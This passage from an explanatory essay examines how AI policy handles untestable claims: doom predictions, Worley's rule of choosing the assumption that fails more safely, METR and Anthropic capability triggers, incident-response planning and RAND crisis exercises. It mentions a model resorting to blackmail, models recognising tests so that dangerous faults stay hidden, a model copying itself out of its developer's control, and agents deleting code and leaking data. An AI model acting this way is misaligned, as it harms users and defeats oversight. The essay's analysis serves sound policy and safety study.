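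Arguments can also expose false reassurance. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. If that is right, a machine could understand exactly what people want without caring about it, so intelligence alone would not give AI systems good goals. The thesis does not show that their goals will be bad.

### Are predictions of doom unfalsifiable?

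*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes the empiricist case against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The book predicts that AI systems trained with current methods will develop goals very different from human ones and, once powerful enough, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those goals. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, an AI company, so they have a stake in the debate.

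Barnett and colleagues ask what Yudkowsky and Soares's theory predicts about systems that come before superintelligence, and do not require a hostile superintelligence as proof. They complain that Yudkowsky and Soares fit the theory to whatever happens, counting a model's bad behavior as support and explaining its good behavior by saying that training taught it to seem friendly.

Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office is trying to poison everyone. The cookies are consistent with the suspicion, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence. As in Yudkowsky's investment scheme, a generous act fits both an innocent motive and a sinister one, and people judge which is more likely from what they know about coworkers or funds. The two sides disagree about whether a well-behaved AI model is more like the coworker or the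 fund, and neither comparison can settle that.

They also read the same incidents differently. Yudkowsky and Soares cite a model that resorted to blackmail and another, Grok, that called itself "MechaHitler", as signs of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail and antisemitism are familiar human behaviours. S.K., a forum user, notes in the point-by-point reply *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* that Grok took on this role after being told not to avoid politically incorrect claims, which would hardly have had that effect on a person. Even human drives would not be very reassuring, since people have committed genocide. The reviewer of Yudkowsky's dialogue adds that even an alien mind would use human language to persuade or threaten people, so humanlike misbehaviour is weak evidence against alien drives.

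S.K. also argues that no current model could survive without people, so a hostile one would gain nothing by attacking now. This argument makes the theory that AI will turn hostile harder to test, which is what Barnett and colleagues object to, but it doesn't make the theory false. The theory that AI will stay friendly is just as hard to test until the two predict different observations. In the dialogue, Yudkowsky gives the example of a coin found in the street. A single toss can refute the theory that it always lands heads but not the theory that it is fair, yet fairness is still the better guess. The difficulty of testing a theory of AI danger is a better reason to avoid great confidence than to dismiss the danger.

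One part of the dispute, whether developers will get only one try, may be easier to check. Yudkowsky and Soares think they will, because a safety method must work on the first system able to kill everyone, and nobody can test it on such a system beforehand. Barnett and colleagues expect many intermediate stages, in which AI systems can sometimes resist control but cannot take over the world. They compare these systems to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but could not defeat humanity. Developers could fix problems along the way, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

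A gradual path would provide more evidence, but it would help only if serious problems appeared while people could still correct them. If models learn to recognise tests before they become dangerous, developers may see fewer of those problems. People can at least check whether faults in each new generation resemble earlier ones and respond to the same remedies.

### Choosing the assumption that fails more safely

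People who cannot settle such questions can still ask which mistake would be worse. In *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, Worley (2019) recommends that researchers accept a higher risk of rejecting an alignment method that would have worked in order to lower the risk of trusting one that will fail. When researchers need an assumption they cannot test, Worley recommends choosing the one that makes them least likely to trust a failing method.

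The argument has four main premises:

- Somebody will eventually build AGI.
- The result will almost certainly be either a great success or a catastrophe, with little in between.
- Trusting a method that fails could therefore do astronomical damage, while rejecting one that works costs much less, mainly through delay.
- Researchers cannot do without assumptions, and they have no reliable way to judge how likely some of them are to be true.

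Suppose researchers have 100 methods, of which 10 would work. A lenient check passes 8 of those 10 and 18 of the other 90, so a method that passes has a 31 percent chance of working. A strict check passes only 3 of the 10 and 1 of the other 90. This raises the chance that a passing method works to 75 percent, but the researchers reject 7 methods that would have worked.

One of Worley's examples is the assumption that moral facts exist. An AGI built on this assumption could use moral facts to settle conflicts between people's wishes, but if there are none, it might impose an arbitrary principle. Worley imagines that Alice wants to be the only one who eats cake, and Bob wants to be the only one who eats pie. Both could have what they want, but an AGI that took the Golden Rule for a moral fact might decide that Alice should go without cake because she wants others to, and that Bob should go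 without pie for the same reason. An AGI that denied moral facts could miss some that exist, though it might still follow them indirectly by learning what people value. Worley concludes that designers should leave the question open.

To reach that conclusion, Worley has to predict how three kinds of AGI would behave, none of which exists. Choosing a safe assumption therefore depends on further assumptions that nobody can test.

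A more serious problem arises if researchers reject every method while other people keep building. If everyone waits for something better, rejection only causes a delay, but Worley's first premise is that somebody will eventually go ahead. Suppose the best available method has a 70 percent chance of working. If its developer rejects it and a less careful competitor uses one with a 50 percent chance, the risk of catastrophe rises from 30 to 50 percent.

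More generally, suppose a competitor goes ahead with probability s, and otherwise everyone waits until a safe method exists. Rejecting the method then leaves a risk of 0.5 × s, which is below 30 percent only if s is less than 0.6. Worley's rule is good advice for a government that can make every developer wait, but it may be bad advice for one cautious company among several.

The rule also depends heavily on the second premise. If most failures would be small enough to recover from, developers could learn by trying methods that might not work, and a strict check would prevent them from gathering that evidence. Barnett and colleagues criticise Yudkowsky and Soares for presenting a similarly stark choice between alignment and extinction.

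### When the benefits are untestable too

If an untestable danger is a reason to slow AI down, an untestable benefit may be a reason to speed it up. Suppose advanced AI would save 5 million lives a year by improving medicine, and a catastrophe would kill 8 billion people. Counting only these lives, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 5 million / 8 billion, or about 0.06 percentage points. If the delay lowers the risk by one point, it saves 75 million lives on balance. If it lowers the risk by 0.01 points, it loses more than 4 million. No current evidence can show which of these risk reductions is closer to the truth.

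Larger stakes do not settle how much evidence AI policy should demand. When weighing the risk of extinction, some people count everyone who might ever be born, which makes even a tiny risk outweigh everything else. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God. But the same reasoning would support building AI quickly if AI could make possible an enormous, happy future that would not otherwise happen.

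Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want to restrict people's freedom, so they examine reasons why estimates of the risk may be too high and set aside reasons why the estimates may be too low. The reader who commented on their essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident in their claim that restricting AI development would probably increase it. Their burden-of-proof rule also works better for actions that affect only the people who choose them, whereas a company that builds a dangerous system imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it.

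Another reason to treat dangers and benefits unequally is that a postponed benefit can still arrive later, whereas nobody can undo an extinction. S.K. argues that even an 80 percent chance of utopia would not justify building a superintelligence with a 20 percent chance of committing genocide. This supports a delay if the delay is temporary and makes a catastrophe less likely. But a later cure will not help people who die in the meantime, and a ban can outlast the reasons for it.

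Officials can also compare how much society would lose from each action if the claim behind it were false. This test applies equally to dangers and benefits. A speculative danger can justify a register of advanced models, and a speculative benefit can justify a small trial of AI in a hospital, because society would lose little if either claim turned out to be wrong. The test works well for most of the rules that Casper and colleagues propose. Officials cannot use it to decide whether to halt AI development, because society could lose a great deal by wrongly halting or wrongly continuing.

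For choices like that, people have to compare the arguments step by step. The claim that a future model will hide its intentions has some support, since current models often suspect they are being tested, but the step from there to human extinction has much less. The medical claim also has a weak step. Kapoor and colleagues agree that AI may well speed up drug discovery, but point out that clinical trials would still take years. Delaying AI by a year might therefore lead to fewer deaths than calculated, and governments could prevent some of those deaths by speeding up trials, whatever they decide about AI.

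## How do current plans for AI deal with what they cannot verify?

Governments and AI companies are planning for advanced AI, although they cannot check many of the claims behind their plans. Some plans from 2025 and 2026 name events that should prompt a change in strategy, and others include measures to limit the damage if an assumption is wrong. Few of these plans specify who must act or by when.

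### Policies that depend on when AGI arrives

In a chapter on strategy, Sarma and colleagues advise American officials on how to plan without knowing when AGI will arrive. Hiring technical experts, learning to test AI systems and setting up forums for international coordination are useful whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Strict near-term safety rules make sense only if AGI is close, while a wait-and-see approach to jobs makes sense only if it is further off. Officials who choose such policies should state the assumption openly and revisit it as evidence comes in.

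Some people argue that officials should always plan for advanced AI to arrive early, because preparing too soon wastes a little money and preparing too late could be disastrous. Sarma and colleagues reply that early rules also do harm, for example by preventing research, and that people overlook this harm because they cannot measure it. Taken to extremes, the argument for preparing early could justify almost any spending on safety.

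Sarma and colleagues favour policies that help on any timeline, but even these assume that officials have time to carry them out. Some heads of leading AI companies expect human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, and Sarma and colleagues accept that many of their proposed preparations might not be ready by then. Nobody can test in advance whether there is enough time, so their only hedge is to start immediately with whatever officials can do fastest.

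Current plans for AI match each policy to a kind of evidence. Security measures should respond to what a model can do in tests, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous even before it is sold. Support for research should continue whatever the forecasts, since stopping and restarting is expensive. Help for workers can wait for signs such as job losses, but governments have to build the system that delivers it beforehand, because that takes years. This schedule assumes that AI will disrupt the job market over years. If millions of people lost their jobs within months, retraining might not help, because there might be no comparable jobs to retrain for.

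The report suggests that officials revise any plan that assumes AGI is far off if AI systems can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, or if AI substantially automates more than 50 percent of AI research. But it warns against treating its indicators as "trip wires" that set off automatic responses. AI systems have already passed professional exams and beaten tests that were meant to stay hard for years, and policy did not change dramatically after any of them.

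The advice is consistent if a trigger leads to a review but doesn't determine the response. But neither trigger has a deadline or a responsible official, so a busy government could easily put the review off.

### Have the two triggers fired?

The best-known measure of the first trigger is METR's time horizon. METR gives AI models software tasks, records or estimates how long each task takes a person, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

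Suppose "several weeks" means at least two working weeks, or 80 hours. If the horizon is now 40 hours, the trigger should fire after one more doubling, in under four months. But *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizon could then be anywhere from 17 hours, which would put the trigger about eight months away, to 92 hours, which would mean it has already fired.

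The doubling time is more reliable, and changed by less than 10 percent in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. But a trigger set at 80 hours depends on the level as well as the trend. Levels are especially uncertain for long tasks, because few people have time to do them. In January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks.

A tenfold increase in an AI's time horizon does not always mean the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside the range of 2 to 30 minutes, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, which is some reassurance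 about a trigger measured in weeks.

A more serious problem is that METR's tasks may be tidier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. For tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison shows how much the estimates depend on the choice of success rate and tasks. It does not show that METR's measurements are wrong, because Naam is criticising extrapolations from METR's measure. An official could pick the lower figures to postpone the review or the higher ones to hold it now.

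A more usable trigger would specify both. For example, the government could keep ten unpublished projects that each took a skilled person at least two weeks, and hold the review when an AI system completes eight of them without help.

The second trigger is harder to check because nobody has agreed how to measure the share of research that AI has automated. Suppose a laboratory has 80 coding tasks that take an hour each and 20 harder tasks that take ten hours each. If AI does all the coding, it has automated 80 percent of the tasks but only 29 percent of the hours. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed, but that estimate, which is partly redacted, doesn't show what share of the research was automated.

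Some evidence suggests that people still do the most difficult part of research. In one of METR's new tests, models designed evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of these evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But AI could automate more than half of the hours spent on research long before it became good at such judgements.

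Sarma and colleagues want developers to track how much code and how many experiments their AI agents produce, how often the agents fail, and which problems researchers hand over to them. Developers may not want to share these figures if their competitors keep theirs private. Until developers share them, outsiders may not know whether the second trigger has fired.

### A threshold that fired on expectation

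Anthropic has a similar trigger in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will manage risks from its models. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company can meet it in two ways. It could have a model able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Or it could "observe or expect" AI-assisted research to double the pace of progress, so that its models improve as much in one year as they otherwise would in two. In the second case, it must be plausible that AI accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

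On November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. The announcement came in an amendment to its S-1, the document a company files with American regulators before selling shares to the public. Anthropic said the decision reflected its expectations of future models and its "overall rate of progress", and not its observations of current ones. A day earlier, it had written in its technical report on Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

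A trigger that a forecast can set off gives people more time to prepare, because benchmark scores improve only after researchers have done the work that produced the better model. Suppose an acceleration takes four months to show up in the scores, and new safeguards take six months to build. A company that waits for the scores will be unprotected for ten months. One that correctly forecasts the acceleration six months ahead will have its safeguards ready when the acceleration begins.

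In its first filing, on October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later, it added that this had already happened.

Waiting for observations would not have removed the need for judgement, because the threshold of 2 lay well within METR's range for the speed-up. METR thought Anthropic might have crossed the threshold by mid-July, but Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

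But a trigger based on expectation is harder for outsiders to check. The filing doesn't name the future models, say how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or give a date. METR saw some of Anthropic's forecasts, but Anthropic would not let it publish them. If progress turned out to be slower than expected, the public would have no stated forecast to compare it with. A less careful company could also avoid its own threshold by saying that it expected no acceleration.

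The setting also matters, because companies list many risks in a share prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits, and investors may find rapid progress attractive. Both motives are reasons to want a forecast that someone can score, though neither is evidence that Anthropic was wrong. The company could give METR a probability, to be published afterwards, that its models will improve at more than twice the old rate in the first half of 2027.

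It would also help if companies said how likely an event must be before they "expect" it. Suppose adding safeguards too late would do nine times as much harm as adding them unnecessarily. Acting early is then worthwhile if the probability p of the acceleration satisfies 9p > 1 − p, or p > 10 percent. A company that waited until the acceleration was more likely than not would wait too long.

It is not yet clear what meeting the threshold will change, and in November Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" of its decision. Its policy includes plans to record critical development work, use AI to look for threats from staff and AI systems, and carry out thorough alignment tests. The records are a useful hedge because they would help people find out what went wrong if an AI system did something harmful during its own development. But they will help only if people, or the AI systems helping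 them, can understand what was recorded, and the filing warns that this may become difficult. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

### Who sees the signposts, and who has to act?

| Signpost | Who can see it | Who has promised to act |
|---|---|---|
| AI completes software projects lasting several weeks | Anyone who tests released models; developers see it earlier | Nobody |
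| AI automates over half of AI research | The developers | Nobody |
| AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress at Anthropic | Anthropic, and METR for the data it reviewed | Anthropic, under its own policy |

AI developers have the most information, but even their promises cover only their own models. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, finds that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each test for dangerous capabilities and promise stronger safeguards, or no release, if a model crosses a threshold. Mengesha argues that these policies implicitly assume that prevention will work.

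This assumption is load-bearing, because if it fails, companies and governments would have to work out a joint response during the crisis. It is also vulnerable, because even if safeguards stop 99 percent of dangerous events, the chance that at least one of 100 independent events gets through is 63 percent. Nor can anyone test the assumption on models that haven't been built.

One of Mengesha's examples is a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to improve itself. Existing policies lack an explicit trigger and response for that case, and it is unclear how dangerous the model would be. The cloud company hosting the model, the developer and the government might each wait for one of the others to act.

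Older industries have arrangements for handling serious incidents. Countries report disease outbreaks under the International Health Regulations, and nuclear regulators use a common scale to rate the severity of accidents. These arrangements developed over decades, partly as people learned from disasters. Mengesha thinks AI incidents may be too severe and unfold too quickly for people to learn the same way.

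The proposed remedy is a Scenario Response Registry. An independent panel would write scenarios, and developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file an if-then plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. A public authority would compare the plans and look for gaps, such as three organisations all expecting a fourth to shut down the same computers. A company could gain access to public computing power by filing a good plan, and could lose a deposit if it failed to act as promised.

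The registry is a hedge in case prevention fails, but it depends on organisations doing in a crisis what they wrote beforehand. Regular drills would test this only partly, because nobody loses money or reputation by acting quickly in a drill. Mengesha also recognises that companies might file plans they cannot or do not intend to carry out, that the scenarios might miss the real crisis, and that having plans on file might make people complacent. These are reasons to start with a small version and revise it. A basic registry needs only some scenarios, a few willing participants, a reviewer and regular exercises.

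Companies may still prefer to stay silent, since announcing a trigger publicly limits their own freedom while everyone shares the benefits. Mengesha cites an experiment on climate cooperation in which people stopped contributing enough to prevent a disaster when they did not know where the threshold was. Sharing plans could reassure each participant that the others intended to act, though it would not reveal the threshold.

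### Preparing to come second

Some national strategies assume that the first country to build AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage over its rivals. Nobody can test this assumption in advance, but leaders who believe it have a strong reason to race. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) consider an all-out race a serious danger to American security. Their strategy does not try to win the race or slow it down.

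Frelinger and Mueller draw on the Cold War, when developments in nuclear strategy made the rivalry between the superpowers more stable. A country that can ride out a nuclear attack, meaning survive it and still respond, gives an enemy less reason to strike first. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry and infrastructure harder to disrupt, and to develop ways of countering an opponent's AI-enabled weapons. These measures would hedge against another country getting ahead and give American leaders less reason to panic if one does.

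The strategy has its own untestable assumption, that a country with weaker AI could still defend itself against one with AGI. Military planners can gather some evidence by having an older AI system defend a network while a newer one attacks it. If the older system begins to lose consistently even when the gap in capability is small, that would be a signpost that the strategy was failing. But tests of today's systems can't show how large the gap would be after AGI.

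In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) makes an economic argument for the same kind of preparation. Jackson expects damaging AI accidents to become normal, because companies are putting unpredictable AI agents into complex systems where faults spread quickly. A country that manages accidents well could therefore overtake one that adopted advanced AI first.

Suppose country A gains $100 billion a year from advanced AI but loses $40 billion a year to accidents. Country B starts three years later, gains the same amount and loses only $10 billion a year. B catches up nine years after A started, when both have made $540 billion after losses, and then moves ahead. But if A's early start raised its gains to $140 billion a year, B would never catch up. Jackson's argument works if the lead is temporary, but it does not settle whether the lead would be temporary, which is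 the question driving the race.

Jackson's assumption about accidents is easier to monitor. AI agents have already deleted companies' code and leaked sensitive information, and tracking the number and cost of such incidents would show whether they were becoming more damaging. In a 2026 survey by the consulting firm Deloitte, only one in five companies said it had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. That is a reason to expect more accidents, but it probably does not reliably predict how severe they will be.

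### Rehearsing a crisis

RAND's "Day After" exercises let officials and experts practise for crises that might follow advances in AI. Girven, one of the organisers, describes 52 sessions using nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 player hours in all. Each session lasts two hours, so the average session had about 13 players.

RAND ran a scenario called Two Moonshots six times. In it, China announces a $200 billion programme to build AGI within twelve months, while an American company says it has already built AGI and asks Washington for help. Participants wanted a credible way to verify such claims, a framework for working with AI companies, and the ability to act quickly.

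In RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, participants' assumptions about a first-mover advantage affected how seriously they considered steps that would help American AI but might destabilise relations with China. They wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether such an advantage would last. Officials could prepare to judge what a new system can do, but they would not have enough evidence to know how long its advantage would last.

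In another scenario, an AI-designed virus accidentally escapes and causes a pandemic while governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten sessions with 119 participants. The recommendations consistently depended on a few judgements, such as whether AI makes biological attacks somewhat easier or changes the threat completely, and whether to restrict AI models or pursue the people who misuse them.

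The participants' highest priority was better surveillance for new diseases. People who have just spent two hours on an imaginary pandemic are likely to ask for this, so the result is weak evidence that surveillance matters more than other precautions. Better surveillance is still a good hedge, because it would help with natural outbreaks even if AI never caused one.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants in a third scenario considered it crucial to prepare before the crisis, with a detailed response plan, more resilient infrastructure and the ability to analyze AI and computer systems rapidly. The exercises can show where experienced people get stuck or disagree, but not whether the measures they ask for would work.

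### Funding a response team before the first serious incident

Suppose a government has to decide in January 2027 whether to fund a body that responds to serious AI incidents. The body would work out what an AI system was doing and coordinate the companies and public agencies that had to stop it. The government can make the decision in a sequence of steps drawn from assumption-based planning, robust decision making and adaptive pathways. This sequence isn't an established standard, and all the numbers in the example are invented.

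The government first states the claim precisely enough to check later: within five years, an AI system will cause at least $1 billion of damage in the country, in an incident that no single organisation can contain.

If the incident happens, the proof will come too late to set up a new body, which needs about two years to hire and train its staff. Records of smaller incidents show how often AI systems fail, but not how often a small failure grows into a large one. The related assumption that existing agencies could cope on their own has not been tested, but the government could test it by holding an exercise next month.

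Officials can then work out which beliefs would change the decision. They assume there will be at most one serious incident, which would cost $4 billion without a coordinated response. The table shows three options, in millions of dollars.

| Option | Cost over five years | Damage avoided if the incident happens |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Fund a core team | 40 | 400 |
| Fund the full body | 200 | 1,000 |

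If the chance of the incident is p, the core team is worth 400p − 40 and the full body is worth 1,000p − 200. The core team is better than doing nothing if p is above 10 percent. The full body is better than the core team if 600p is more than 160, or p is above about 27 percent. A planner who wanted to minimise the largest regret would choose the full body whatever the value of p.

One minister puts the chance at 15 percent and another at 30. Both think funding the core team is better than doing nothing, and they disagree only about whether to fund the full body. A third minister, who puts the chance at 5 percent, would fund neither on these figures.

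As a reversible first step, the government can fund the core team for one year at $8 million, with staff on loan from other agencies. The team would write a response plan, agree on contacts with AI developers, and run four exercises. If the team then closes, the government will have lost little more than that year's money.

The exercises could resolve the dispute between the first two ministers even if the odds remain uncertain. If they show that delays come from unclear legal powers, extra staff may achieve nothing, and both ministers should accept the core team. If they show that the core team is too small to help several organisations at once, the full body might prevent 40 percent of the damage, or $1.6 billion, instead of $1 billion. That would make it the better choice whenever the chance is above about 13 percent, so both ministers should support it. The exercises will not measure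 the savings exactly, but they can show which problem is more serious.

For the minister who says 30 percent, the chance in the first year is about 7 percent, and the larger body's extra staff could have prevented another $600 million of damage that year. Starting small therefore adds an average of about $41 million in damage and saves $32 million in costs. The minister gives up about $9 million on average to learn whether the larger body is worth building, or less if it could not have been ready that year.

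The government also chooses its signposts, with someone to watch each one and a stated response.

| Signpost | Who watches | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| In two of the four exercises, agencies take over a day to agree who is in charge | An outside observer | The prime minister's office assigns the powers within 60 days |
| An AI incident anywhere in the world causes over $100 million of damage | The core team | Ministers hold the review within 30 days |
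| AI completes eight of ten unpublished two-week software projects alone | The national testing institute | The team repeats the exercises with a more capable imagined system |
| Fewer than half of the largest developers have shared response plans by September 2027 | The core team | The responsible minister proposes a law requiring them |

The list omits a year without a serious incident because it would barely help to tell the ministers' estimates apart. After such a year, someone who had trusted the first two estimates equally would lower the probability that the second was right only from 50 percent to 49.

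The review takes place on January 31, 2028, unless a signpost triggers it earlier. Someone from outside the core team should lead it, because the team's head will probably want the team to grow. The ministers can close the team, keep it or build the full body. If an election or another crisis prevents a decision, the team continues at its current size for six months, which would cost $4 million. This keeps the team from closing by accident, since it might not be rebuilt in time for the next incident.
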